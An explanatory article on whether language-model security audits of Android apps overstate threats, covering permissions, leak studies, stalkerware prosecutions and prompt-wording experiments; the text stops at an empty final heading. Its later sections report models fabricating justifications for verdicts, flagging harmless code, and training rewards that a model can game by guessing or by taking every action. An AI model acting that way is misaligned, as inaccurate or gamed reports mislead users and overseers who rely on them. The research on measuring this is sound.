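# Do security reports written by language models overstate threats, and how can their claims be checked?

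## What a security report claims and what a permission shows

A security report lists the problems someone has found in a piece of software. Each item, called a finding, consists of a claim about the software, the evidence for it and usually a severity grade, such as low, medium, high or critical. Human analysts used to write these reports with the help of scanning tools. Language models now write them too, for anyone who can upload an app or point to a code repository, and the person who receives the report often can't read the code.

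Security reports written by language models tend to include harm claims, which state that someone is or could be hurt, for instance by stalking, eavesdropping or theft. Sometimes the only evidence for a harm claim is that the software has a permission, an entry by which it asks the system for access to something such as the microphone. No study seems to have counted the harm claims that rest on permissions alone, so it is unknown how often models go beyond their evidence in this way. The closest evidence comes from tests of models that look for malicious software, tests of scanners for AI agents' add-ons, and software maintainers' verdicts on the vulnerability reports they receive.

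### How a model audits software

An Android app arrives on a phone as an APK, a single compressed file. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) describes its contents as a manifest, which lists the app's components and permissions, and the program, compiled into bytecode that the phone runs. Few people could read the bytecode, but a decompiler turns it back into something close to source code. The auditor gives a language model the manifest and the source or decompiled code, asks for problems, and gets back a list of findings with severities.

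The model may see only part of the app. Nguyen, Carminati and Ferrari (2025), in *LLMs on support of privacy and security of mobile apps*, note that input limits prevent an auditor from loading an app's entire source code into a model, so a person or program has to choose extracts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable and Interpretable Mobile App Risk Analysis via Large Language Models*, built MARS, a system that makes this choice an explicit step. It filters hundreds of an app's features down to those relevant to a given risk, and a language model then judges those and writes the report.

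One of its sample reports concerns a music app. The evidence field lists user comments about advertising and money withdrawals, other packages the app launched, an average of about 21 pop-ups, and several advertising libraries identified by an antivirus engine. A separate field gives the conclusion that the app shows "App Morphing", meaning that it changes its function after installation to reveal features it hid during review. Separating the fields helps a reader check the conclusion against the evidence. A chatbot simply asked for an audit may combine the two in one sentence.

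Yang and colleagues scored MARS on both tasks with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds. MARS got 0.934 for retrieving evidence and 0.838 for identifying the risk. This gap is consistent with the idea that spotting a suspicious detail is easier than deciding what it means, but it is weak evidence on its own because the tasks differ. Yang and colleagues also warn that fluent but false output could lead a store to remove an innocent app.

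All of this can happen without anyone running the app. Reading code is called static analysis, while running the software and watching what it does is called dynamic analysis. Static analysis can in principle consider every path through a program, including those a tester would never trigger, but it produces no record of what the program does when it runs. Solanki and colleagues write that static analysis can suggest that a problem is likely to arise if the available code gets executed, but that code may never be executed. Developers can also defeat static analysis by scrambling their code or by having the app download more code later.

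Dynamic analysis, by contrast, records behaviour that did happen, but only on the paths the tester exercised. Nguyen and colleagues add that an app can appear to behave well, for instance by asking for consent and then ignoring the answer. Analysts therefore often read the code first to find the risky parts, then run those parts. Language models can also help run an app by tapping through its screens, but a model that has received only a file has only read it. When its report states that an app "records" or "sends" something, the verb describes code, and nobody may have seen the app do it.

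### What a permission is

Android runs each app in a sandbox that isolates it from other apps and from most of the phone. For an app to reach anything outside its sandbox, the developer must declare a permission in the manifest. According to Solanki and colleagues, permissions enforce a protection policy and describe the app's capabilities. A capability is what software could do with its access and code, whether or not it ever does.

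An app doesn't always get the permissions it declares. According to Google's *Permissions on Android*, the system grants install-time permissions automatically when the user installs the app. Runtime permissions, which cover more sensitive data and actions, require a prompt that the user can refuse. A few special permissions, such as drawing over other apps, have to be turned on in the settings. Google officially labels runtime permissions "dangerous", but the label describes a category of access that both legitimate camera apps and spyware can request. Reporting that an app "requests dangerous permissions" therefore only restates the category and doesn't show that the app is a threat.

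An Android app that lists the microphone permission in its manifest must meet other conditions before it can record. According to Google's *MediaRecorder overview*, the app needs the permission RECORD_AUDIO, and since Android 6.0 it must also ask the user for approval at run time. Since Android 9, an app in the background can't use the microphone unless it runs a foreground service, a component that keeps working while the system shows a persistent notification. Android 12 added a status bar icon that appears while an app uses the microphone or camera. Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information* also describes a dashboard, on supported phones, that shows which apps used the microphone and when, and a switch that makes every app receive silent audio.

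Location permissions work similarly. ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION usually gives a position to within about 50 metres, according to Google's *Request location permissions*, but the user can choose to grant only an approximate location, accurate to about 3 square kilometres, even if the manifest requests a precise one. Since Android 10, an app has needed a further permission, ACCESS_BACKGROUND_LOCATION, to track a phone's location from the background. On older versions, foreground access included background access. The same manifest entry can therefore allow different access on different phones, so a finding that omits the Android version is incomplete.

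Google's *Manifest.permission* defines INTERNET as the permission that lets an app open network sockets, which are connections to other machines. Android grants it at installation without asking the user. An app needs it to load an advertisement or back up a file. The permission does not show what data travels over the connection.

Many apps also declare permissions that they don't use. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) analysed 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each and found at least one sign of excessive or careless data handling in 7,548 of them, about three quarters. That total includes unnecessary requests for sensitive permissions, but also other signs, such as sensitive data flowing to the network, so the share of apps with unused permissions may be smaller. In *Security and Privacy Assessment of U.S. and Non-U.S. Android E-Commerce Applications*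 (2025), the American shopping apps declared an average of about 20 permissions each and used about 7. Researchers call such apps over-privileged. This is a real fault, because a later update or an intruder could use the extra access, but an app has not recorded anyone with a permission it hasn't used.

The access may also serve someone other than the app's developer. Most apps include advertising or analytics libraries written by other companies, and on Android these inherit every permission the user has granted to the app. *SCOPE* (2026) describes "permission piggybacking", in which a library checks which permissions the app already has and collects the data they make available. Developers often don't know in detail what their libraries do. A worry about a location permission can therefore be justified even if the developer has no use for the user's location, because an advertising company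 might collect it through its library.

A manifest cannot show what happens to data after the app gets it. Liao and Xing write that Android's permission system controls which data an app can reach, while the developer decides how the app handles it afterwards. *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?* (2025) similarly treats manifests and settings as evidence of what an app may do or is meant to do, and function calls and networking code as evidence of how data moves. An auditor has to look in the code or the app's traffic for the data flow, which is the path data takes from where the app reads it to where the app stores or sends it.

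Permissions are still useful evidence, mostly when they are missing. If an app lacks the RECORD_AUDIO permission, Android should refuse its attempts to record, so the app would need another way to eavesdrop, such as a flaw in Android itself. Having the permission only leaves eavesdropping possible, though that possibility is sometimes worth worrying about. Solanki and colleagues mention video-conferencing apps with legitimate microphone access that can monitor the microphone even while the user is muted, which most users would not expect.

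### Browser extensions and agent skills

Browser extensions have manifests too. In Chrome, the manifest lists the browser functions and websites that the extension may access. Google's *Declare permissions* distinguishes permissions that take effect at installation from optional ones that the user grants later. Some permissions trigger a warning that describes the most the permission allows. For example, the "tabs" permission triggers the warning "Read your browsing history", according to Google's *Permissions list*, but the developer might only want to open new tabs, as Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* notes. A model overstates the threat if its report presents the warning as a description of what the extension does.

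An agent skill is a package that an AI agent loads to do a task. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a folder with a text file of instructions, though the author can add executable scripts. An optional field lists tools that are pre-approved for the skill, but the field is experimental and support for it varies between agents. The list is therefore a poor guide to what a skill can reach, which depends heavily on the access the user has already given the agent. An auditor needs to read the instructions as well as the code, because a sentence in plain English can direct the agent to do something harmful.

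### Malicious, vulnerable or merely buggy

Reports on all these kinds of software tend to blur the distinctions between malicious, vulnerable and buggy software. Malicious software is designed to act against its user. Vulnerable software has a flaw that an attacker can use to cross a security boundary, for instance to read another person's files. Buggy software does something wrong, but not in a way that helps an attacker. The difference matters because the reader should delete malicious software, patch vulnerable software (or stop using it until a patch exists), and report an ordinary bug but keep using the software.

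A note-taking app might save its notes in a folder that other apps can read. If the developer did this so that a partner company's app could harvest the notes, the app is malicious. If the developer was careless and a hostile app could copy the notes, the app is vulnerable. If the app stores only its colour settings there, the problem is a bug at most. The line of code that saves the file could be identical in all three cases, so quoting it does not show which one applies. There are also grey areas, such as Google's category of "mobile unwanted software" for apps that do things like collect the user's phone number without consent, whether or not anyone would call them malware.

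The cases differ in their threat model, which is the report's stated or implied account of who may attack, what they control and what the user trusts. The attacker is the developer in the case of malicious software, and someone else in the case of a vulnerability. Exploiting a vulnerability usually requires preconditions, which are things that must already be true. To steal the notes, the attacker must first get a hostile app onto the same phone, and the user may have to grant that app access to files.

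A proof of concept is a working demonstration of the attack, in this case a small test app that copies a note out of the folder. It shows that the attack works when the preconditions hold, but not that anyone has carried it out against a real user.

### A voice-memo app, invented for illustration

A hypothetical voice memo app lists RECORD_AUDIO, ACCESS_FINE_LOCATION and INTERNET in its manifest. A language model audits the app and writes in its report that it "can secretly record conversations and track users, enabling stalking".

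The sentence contains several claims, some much stronger than others. The claim that the app can record conversations might mean only that it is a voice recorder. "Secretly" adds the claim that the user would not know a recording was under way. "Track" is stronger than "locate" because tracking requires someone or something to keep a series of positions over time, while a single position attached to a memo is only a label. "Enabling stalking" assumes a stalker with a victim and some way to get the data. The sentence does not include a claim that data leaves the phone, although a reader who notices INTERNET in the manifest will probably assume it does.

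The word "can" is also ambiguous. It might mean that Android would allow the recording, that the app's current code would make it under some condition, or that somebody could change the code to make it. The threat model is also missing. The stalker could be the developer, an outsider who breaks into a server, or a partner who picks up the unlocked phone, and each possibility would need different evidence. Nobody has examined the code yet, so none of these claims has been confirmed or ruled out.

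### Three ways to overstate

An overstated claim is stronger than the evidence offered for it, but it can still be true. If a report infers from an app's manifest alone that the app is spying on its users, the claim is overstated even if the app is spying, because an app that isn't could have the same manifest.

The crudest way to overstate a threat is to make something up, such as a function that does not exist or an upload to a server that appears nowhere in the app. Someone who can search the code has a good chance of catching this, at least if the report gives a file and line number.

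A report can also get the facts right and still overstate the severity. The readable notes folder is a real flaw, but an attacker needs a hostile app on the same phone to exploit it. A grade of "critical" would suggest that any stranger could do so remotely. Readers need to know the preconditions to catch this, and a report can omit them even if everything it states is true.

The remaining way to overstate a threat is to present a possible harm as likely or actual. A report may use "does" in place of "could", or claim that the app "enables" a harm that would require a hostile developer. This is harder to spot than an invented function because the supporting details may all be real. A reader who opens the voice-memo app's manifest will find RECORD_AUDIO where the report puts it, and may then believe the claim about stalking too.

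## From a permission to demonstrated misuse: the steps of evidence

Several other things must be true for the RECORD_AUDIO permission in the voice-memo app's manifest to have been used to stalk someone, and each needs its own evidence. The table lists them roughly in the order an auditor would reach them, starting from the manifest.

| Step | Evidence that establishes it | Can the code alone settle it? |
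|---|---|---|
| The app declares the permission | An entry in the manifest | Yes |
| The code calls a function that the permission protects, such as one that starts a recording | The call itself, at a named file and line | Usually, unless the developer scrambled the code or the app downloads it later |
| The call is reachable, meaning that the program can get to it from a real entry point | A path to the call from a screen, a button or a background event | Often, but some paths depend on values that exist only when the app runs |
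| The data leaves the device | Code that passes the data to a network request or, better, captured traffic that contains it | In part: code can show where the data would go |
| The developer doesn't disclose the flow, or it serves no stated purpose | The privacy policy, the notices on screen and the app's advertised function | No, though code can show which notices exist |
| The behaviour occurs at run time | A test that records what the app did | No |
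| The software has harmed someone or belongs to a known campaign | Victims' accounts, investigators' reports or court records | No |

An auditor who has only the code can establish that an app holds a permission and has a working code path to the function that permission protects, and can often tell where the data would go. The auditor needs evidence from outside the code to establish whether the user agreed to this, whether it happens, and whether anyone was harmed.

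Investigators can confirm the steps out of order, and not every case involves all of them. Someone who captures an app's traffic may see a photo leave the phone before reading any code, and some apps get data without holding the permission for it. But a harm claim needs evidence for every step it relies on, and researchers have measured how many apps meet the earlier steps but not the later ones.

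### Permissions that apps never use

Over-privileged apps fail the second step, because they never call anything the extra permission protects. In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) studied 940 apps from Google's store to see which permissions their code needed. The official documentation gave permission requirements for only 78 functions, so they first ran their own tests, which found 1,259 functions with such requirements. They then built a tool, Stowaway, that lists the protected functions an app calls and compares the permissions those functions need with the ones the app requests.

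The tool Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps, about 36%, for requesting a permission they didn't need. The researchers checked its results by hand on another 40 apps. It had flagged 18 of them, and 17 did have an unnecessary permission.

Among the flagged apps whose calls Stowaway could fully trace, 56% had only one unnecessary permission. Of the apps that needlessly requested the camera permission, 81% opened the phone's own camera app to take the picture, in which case only the camera app needs the permission. Some developers had copied wrong advice from message boards, and others had apparently left in a permission meant for testing. Felt and colleagues note that developers could also benefit from requesting permissions before they needed them, because at the time an app would not update automatically if the new version requested more permissions. Still, if a language model finds an unexplained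 camera permission and suggests a malicious reason for it, developer error is the better first guess.

These apps date from 2010, but the American shopping apps in the 2025 assessment suggest that the gap hasn't closed. That assessment covered one kind of app and used a different method, so the two results don't establish a trend.

### What researchers saw when they ran the apps

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) is the study most directly relevant to claims of eavesdropping. It examined 17,260 Android apps from Google Play and three Chinese stores for any that send photos, video or sound over the internet without the user expecting it.

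Pan and colleagues first examined the apps' permissions and code. About 44% of the apps requested the microphone permission and about 76% the camera permission. These shares are higher than in a random sample because the researchers had picked some 8,000 of the apps for requesting one or the other. About 70% of the apps contained calls to camera functions, so some requested the camera permission without having code to use it. On Google Play, slightly more apps contained calls to audio functions (46.2%) than requested the microphone permission (45.7%), so some contained recording code that Android would have blocked. The researchers suspect that much of this code was in libraries that developers had included but never used.

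Next the researchers ran 9,100 of the apps, mostly ones whose permissions or code made a leak more likely. A program tapped at random through each app on a real phone for up to 16 minutes. Meanwhile, the researchers captured the traffic, decrypted it where they could and searched it for media files. They had loaded each phone with decoy photos, a short video and a sound clip, in case an app uploaded existing files instead of recording new ones.

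The researchers found 21 cases of media leaving a phone. They judged nine of these unexpected. In three more, the upload was expected but the app sent it unencrypted, so someone on the same network could have seen it. That makes 12 leaks from 9,100 apps. Thousands of these apps had permission to use the microphone, but the researchers didn't catch any of them sending audio.

This result doesn't prove that no app was listening. Pan and colleagues did not examine what apps do in the background, where a covert recorder would probably work. Random tapping rarely gets past a login screen. The search also depended on recognisable media files, and the researchers found two voice assistants that turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded only the text. The absence of audio is decent evidence that ordinary apps weren't routinely uploading recordings while people used them, but much weaker evidence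 about spyware whose developer took care to hide it.

The tests did catch screen recording that an audit of permissions would have missed, because Android required no permission for it. GoPuff, a delivery app, included an analytics library called Appsee, which started recording the screen as soon as the user opened the app and sent the video to Appsee's server. The video could include the user's ZIP code, and Android did not notify the user of the recording. After the researchers reported it, GoPuff removed the library and updated its privacy policy. A conference app similarly sent screenshots to a testing company, TestFairy, and one showed a message to another attendee.

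These two libraries also show why reachability matters. Sixteen of the apps contained TestFairy's library, but only one called its screenshot functions. A model's report that "this app contains code that can capture your screen" would have been true of all 16, but that code would have been a reason to worry in only one.

To decide which flows were unexpected, Pan and colleagues looked beyond the traffic and asked whether the upload served the app's main purpose, whether the developer told the user about it, whether similar apps did the same, and whether the app encrypted the data. They judged the uploads from several photo editors unexpected because the apps sent pictures to a server for processing without any sign on screen. Yet the privacy policies of three of these apps, including FaceApp, listed users' photos among the information the apps collect. The researchers called that disclosure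 arguably misleading, though another reviewer might have accepted it.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Solanki and colleagues describe, explains why such cases are hard. Under this theory, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. An analyst can tell from the code that a photo goes to a server, but the norm depends on what people who edit photos consider acceptable, and they may not agree.

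### Apps that took data without the permission

Even a missing permission doesn't prove that an app is safe. In *50 Ways to Leak Your Data*, Reardon, Feal and colleagues (2019) looked for apps that obtained data Android should have refused them. They ran about 250,000 versions of 88,113 apps from the American Google Play store for ten minutes each, on phones they had modified to log what the apps did. Then they searched the network traffic for data that the sending app had no permission to read. When they found some, they reverse-engineered the responsible code to learn how it had obtained the data.

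One method passed data from apps that had a permission to apps that didn't. Libraries from two Chinese companies, Baidu and Salmonads, read the phone's IMEI, a number that identifies the handset and is very hard to change, when they were in an app with permission to see it. They saved the number in a file on the memory card. Apps that had the same library but not the permission then read the file. To confirm this for Salmonads, the researchers replaced the file's contents with random values and saw the library send those values to the company. One of the apps that sent an IMEI to Baidu was Hong Kong Disneyland's official app. A different app, which had no location permission, worked out where users had been from data stored in their photos.

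Reardon and colleagues then searched all their apps for the same pieces of code, which gives an unusually direct measure of the distance between having code and using it:

| Data taken without permission | Apps seen taking it | Other apps that contained the code |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's MAC address, a network identifier | 42 | 12,408 |
| The IMEI | 13 | 159 |

For each app that the researchers saw taking the MAC address, about 295 others only contained the code to do so. Some of those may have run it in situations that random tapping never produced. Others held the permission, so sending the data broke no rule and the search didn't count it. Reardon and colleagues say that reading code gives an upper bound on what apps do, and running them gives a lower bound. A security report that counts only what is in the code gives the higher figure, which is best read as a rough upper bound.

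The phones in this study ran Android 6, and Google made several changes in Android 10 after the researchers reported their findings, so these particular tricks may no longer work. Even so, the claim "the app has no location permission, so it cannot track you" also goes beyond its evidence, in this case by being too reassuring.

### Why code seldom settles a claim about stalking

Eavesdropping by an app's developer leaves traces in the app, but stalking usually involves a third person, who puts the software on someone else's phone or gets into their account. *Regulating Stalkerware Use* (2020), a policy brief from Duke University's CPGVI, defines stalkerware as software that lets a remote user monitor another person's device "without that user's consent and without explicit, persistent notification", in a way that facilitates abuse, intentionally or not. An auditor can look in the code for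 remote monitoring and for a notification, but can't tell from the code whether the person being monitored consented.

A family-safety app could have identical permissions and network traffic whether two sisters agree to share their locations or a man installs it on his wife's phone while she sleeps. Researchers call such software dual-use. In *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues (2022) point out that apps capable of surveillance are easy to obtain because they can have legitimate uses, such as locating children.

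Some products are much less ambiguous, and official action against their sellers shows roughly what evidence a claim about stalking needs. In 2021 the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, alleged that a company trading as SpyFone had sold apps that let buyers secretly monitor another person's photos, messages and movements. One of the apps also let the buyer switch on the phone's microphone remotely. Buyers had to disable some of the phone's protections to install the software, which then appeared in the settings as "System Service" to make it harder to notice. The FTC also alleged that the company took no reasonable steps to ensure that customers used the apps lawfully.

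The company and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, settled under an order that bans them from selling any surveillance product. On 8 December 2025, the FTC refused to lift the ban, according to EPIC's *FTC Denies Stalkerware CEO's Attempt to Evade Consent Decree* (2025). EPIC is a privacy group that had filed comments on the case.

An auditor could have found part of this evidence in the software. A monitoring app named as if it were a system component is disguised from the phone's owner, and that misleading name is far stronger evidence than a microphone permission. The installation instructions and the evidence of the company's attitude to its customers came from outside the code.

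The criminal case over pcTattletale, another monitoring product, depended even more on evidence from outside the software. Its maker, Bryan Fleming, pleaded guilty in January 2026 to making, possessing or selling a device knowing that buyers would primarily use it for secret interception. CyberScoop's *pcTattleTale stalkerware maker sentence includes fine, supervised release* reports that the plea agreement describes what the software recorded, but also states that Fleming advertised to people who wanted to spy on spouses or partners without their knowledge. A federal agent had also talked to him while posing as a customer and marketing affiliate. An auditor who had only the program could not have known about the advertisements or those conversations.

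Even after the stalkerware seller Fleming pleaded guilty, the scale of the harm remained unclear. heise online's *Stalkerware sales treated lightly by US court* notes that no victim submitted a statement to the court. Someone who broke into the service's systems reported 138,000 customers, while Fleming put the figure at around 1,200 a year. His was the first American conviction of a stalkerware seller since 2014, so the lack of a court case against an app is very poor evidence that nobody is misusing it.

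### The case for warning from permissions alone

One might conclude that a report should keep quiet about stalking until somebody has documented a victim. There are good reasons to disagree.

Security engineers have long held to the principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. On this view an unused microphone permission is a fault because someone could exploit it later. An engineer can recommend removing it without establishing what the developer intended, and the fix takes little work. NowSecure, a company that sells app testing, makes this case to businesses and cites advice from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, to deny nonessential permissions and remove unused apps.

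The two possible mistakes also differ greatly in the harm they can do. A false alarm may lead someone to give up a convenient app, while a missed threat may leave someone in physical danger. *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, by Chatterjee, Doerfler and colleagues, relates an account of an abusive partner who tracked a woman's phone, kicked in the front door of a building and got as far as its lobby. The paper also cites figures that 1 in 4 women and 1 in 10 men in the United States experience sexual violence, physical violence or stalking by a partner during their lives. Whoever writes a security report does not know which of its readers are among them.

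People also can't count on someone else to catch the spyware first. Apple reviews apps before admitting them to its store, but UltraMob, commercial spyware that posed as a support app and targeted Italian iPhone users, stayed there for six months, according to The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026). Many people also want to buy spyware. *Digitally watched without consent* (2026), from the Australian policy institute ASPI, describes April 2026 news reports that thousands of men had joined Telegram groups to buy software for secretly monitoring their partners.

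Dual-use apps are perhaps the best argument for flagging an app's access before anyone has demonstrated misuse. If a stalker can use ordinary software, a clean code audit can't rule out stalking, and the app's access may be the only warning before someone is harmed.

### How little a common permission reveals

A request for a permission that Google labels dangerous is a weak warning sign because most apps make one. NowSecure assessed more than 378,000 Android apps over a year and found that 62% requested at least one. The company also cites a count by the news site Cybernews, which found that the 50 top apps on Google Play listed an average of 11 dangerous permissions each. Harmful apps are far rarer. Solanki and colleagues cite an Android security report from 2018, which found that potentially harmful apps affected 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from Google Play. That figure is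 old and counts devices instead of apps, but even with a large error, the gap would still be very large.

Suppose every harmful app held a dangerous permission. About 62% of harmless apps hold one too, so finding one would multiply the odds that an app is harmful by only about 1.6 (1 divided by 0.62), which barely matters when those odds start out tiny. Some permissions are less common, and a microphone permission should be more suspicious in a calculator than in a voice recorder. But Felt and colleagues found that developers also request odd permissions by mistake, so even a strange request is mainly a reason to look at the code.

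A false alarm can also do harm beyond the app it concerns. Felt and colleagues worried that needless permission requests teach people to accept dangerous ones casually, and a stalking warning on every second app could have much the same effect. It could even harm someone whose partner really is tracking them, because a report that gives the same warning about the weather app, the voice recorder and the supermarket's loyalty app doesn't help them find the family-safety app that their partner set up.

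The dual-use argument has a similar weakness. A clean audit can't rule out stalking, but a permission can't help to identify it either, because the sisters and the suspicious husband have the same app with the same permissions. To distinguish the two cases, an investigator would need to know who installed the app, who else can log in to the account and whether the person carrying the phone knows about it. A report could recommend checking these facts without claiming that the app enables stalking.

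These objections don't undermine the principle of least privilege, which doesn't depend on any prediction about stalkers. If an app has access to the microphone but no feature that needs it, the user has a good reason to switch that access off, and a report can recommend this based on the manifest and the code. Missing a harmful app is also worse than checking a harmless one, which justifies a closer look at apps with sensitive access, especially any that hide their icon, use a misleading name or require the user to disable the phone's protections. Relatively few honest apps have reason to do these things, so they are much better reasons for alarm than a permission that most apps share.

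## Why models write harms that the code does not show

A language model that finds RECORD_AUDIO in the voice-memo app's manifest could report only that the app requests microphone access. Researchers and software maintainers have proposed several reasons why it might also mention stalking. They have run direct, controlled tests of only one, the wording of the request, by changing the wording and keeping the code the same. The other reasons rest on theory, on errors researchers diagnosed afterwards, or on maintainers' experience. Most of the evidence concerns vulnerabilities in code, so it applies to claims about stalking only by analogy.

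### Harms that come with the vocabulary

A language model learns which words tend to appear together. Security writers usually associate the microphone permission with eavesdropping and the location permission with tracking, because few people publish articles about apps that use the microphone for an ordinary purpose. The presence of RECORD_AUDIO may therefore be enough for a model to write that an app eavesdrops, whatever the surrounding code does.

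This is plausible, but no experiment seems to have tested it on permissions. A researcher could test it by giving the permission and its functions neutral names in some copies of an app and comparing the reports. The nearest evidence comes from code review. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave six models files in which developers had already fixed a known vulnerability. They checked 240 of the models' flags by hand and found 181 false alarms. The models did sometimes flag a function for its risky name without considering how the code used it, but this accounted for only 13% of the false alarms.

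*Beyond True or False* (2026) tested more broadly whether a model's reasoning depended on the flaw or on the code's appearance, by rewriting code so that it looked different but behaved the same. Models struggled to keep a long chain of reasoning connected to evidence in complex code. The paper's own system, which requires reasoning to stay tied to evidence, reduced false alarms by about 25% on average.

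### Facts that the model does not have

A model can't consider an innocent explanation it hasn't been given. An auditor who supplies only the voice-memo app's manifest may not have told the model that the app records voice. A model given a single function may lack information about what calls it, what it is documented to do or who counts as an attacker under the threat model.

In *TraceRAG*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) describe several errors of this kind. In their system, one language model summarises each piece of a decompiled Android app. The system then retrieves the pieces relevant to a question, such as whether the app downloads files in the background, and another model analyses them. In a test on 100 apps, the system wrongly reported that three were silently downloading files when they were only making ordinary connections. The model had no access to what was at the web address,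 and Zhang and colleagues think this led it to treat an ambiguous connection as malicious. The system had similar trouble with apps that send text messages. An app may send one to verify a phone number, and the system could not always establish whether the user had agreed to it.

These explanations were proposed after the errors were found. A proper test would give the model the missing fact and check whether it still reports the harm. Experiments that remove the calling code come closer to this, but they cover only one kind of missing fact.

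Many errors also have causes other than missing context. In 19% of the 181 false alarms that Alexopoulos and colleagues examined, the model treated a value as attacker-controlled, and in 9% it missed a protection in the surrounding software framework. More context might have prevented both kinds of error. But in 40% the model missed a safety check in the file it was reviewing, and in 39% it made a false statement about what the code does. Some false alarms had more than one cause. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) attributes only about 15% of 5,896 false positives to missing context from other functions.

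### Requests that presuppose a problem

The prompt "Find the vulnerabilities in this app" implies that the app has some. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such wording on eight models, using 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and a harmless counterpart for each. One prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and another asked it to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". The table shows how much more of the code, in percentage points, the models flagged when asked to identify violations.

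| Model | Increase for vulnerable code | Increase for harmless code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Average of all eight models | 19.6 | 18.3 |

The models caught more real flaws, but false alarms rose by almost as much. According to Shahriar and colleagues, the wording made models more willing to answer "vulnerable" without making them better at recognising which code was. Most of the change came from the request for violations, which raised detection by about 16 points compared with a neutral prompt, while the request to verify lowered it by only 3.5. The researchers acknowledge that the two prompts set somewhat different tasks, but neither task justifies flagging harmless code.

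An earlier verdict in the prompt can also influence a model, though not always in the expected direction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 32 percentage points more of the harmless code when told that an automated analysis had marked it "vulnerable" rather than "safe", while GPT 5.2 flagged 11 points less.

A model that changes its verdict may also invent a reason for the new one. In another test, the prompt attributed the code to a senior security engineer, and GPT 5.2 labeled nine pieces of code "vulnerable" that it had labeled "safe" under other prompts. All nine were vulnerable, but the model identified the actual flaw in only two. Two more explanations were partly right and five were clearly wrong. In one case, duplicate names in an input file could crash the program, but the model reported a memory error that did not exist. The researchers had limited explanations to ten words, which may have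 made them worse.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also varied the wording, using five prompts on 497 files, about half of them vulnerable and half fixed. Telling the model that bugs were present changed little for five of the six models, because they flagged at least 88% of the fixed files even with a neutral prompt. About a quarter of the flags that the researchers checked pointed to other, genuine bugs, so the rate of false alarms was lower than the rate of flags.

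Reassuring wording had a much larger effect. When the prompt asserted that the code was free of the specific flaw, GPT-4o-mini flagged 2% of the fixed files instead of 97%, but its detection of vulnerable files also fell from 97% to 4%. Claude Opus 4.5 changed less, flagging 71% of the fixed files instead of 88% and detecting 89% of the vulnerable ones instead of 96%. Newer models have since replaced those in both experiments and may respond differently. Even so, telling a model that an app is safe is a poor way to reduce overstatement, because it can suppress real findings along with false ones.

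### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models state falsehoods confidently partly because of how developers grade them. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores better on average by guessing than by admitting uncertainty, however unlikely the guess is to be right.

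Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state a confidence threshold, t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its formula gives 3.) Suppose a test question asks whether an app uploads its recordings, and the model's best guess is "yes". Its expected scores would be:

| Chance that "yes" is right | "Yes", with no penalty | "Yes", with a 3-point penalty | "I don't know" |
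|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.3 − (0.7 × 3) = −1.8 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 − (0.2 × 3) = 0.2 | 0 |

Under ordinary grading, the model should answer "yes" in both cases. With the penalty, it should do so only in the second.

The researchers looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". None of the ten grades security reports, and the researchers didn't test whether different scoring would change an audit. Their argument explains why a model avoids answering "cannot tell" better than why it avoids answering "nothing found", because "safe" can be the right answer if a test includes harmless code. A model that guesses scores better by guessing "vulnerable" only if most of the test code is vulnerable, or if the grader counts the flaws the model finds and ignores its false alarms.

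Some rewards designed for security models have related problems. *From SFT to RL* (2026) warns that a vulnerability detector in training can earn a reward by guessing a common type of flaw, even if its reasoning is wrong. *OpenSec* (2026) presents a training environment for agents that respond to attacks rather than audit code. Its scoring deducts half a point for each "unknown" in the agent's account of the attack. It also caps the penalties for false alarms, so an agent that takes every available action can score well. It isn't known whether the models people use for audits learned from rewards like these.

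*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes language models as "optimised for plausibility, not correctness". In one example, more than 80 AI agents endorsed a supposed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, including some instructed to argue against the findings. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. If many models agree because a claim is plausible, their agreement adds little evidence that it is true.

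### Bounties and attention

Some exaggeration starts with the person submitting the report, who may be paid more for a more severe flaw. In *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier (2026) reports on a talk by Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The curl project had offered $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg said was why "every report is labeled critical". He also said that a model will make a problem sound horrible if a person asks it to.

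This explanation rests on a maintainer's experience, but curl's decision to end its bounty in January 2026 provided a rough natural experiment. In early February, Stenberg wrote that the first data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. An audience member at his talk described a 600% increase in such reports at a project that had never paid a bounty. People may send them for recognition, or because they sincerely believe the model's output. None of this explains a harm claim in an audit that someone runs privately on an app they use.

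### Two systems that write about risk

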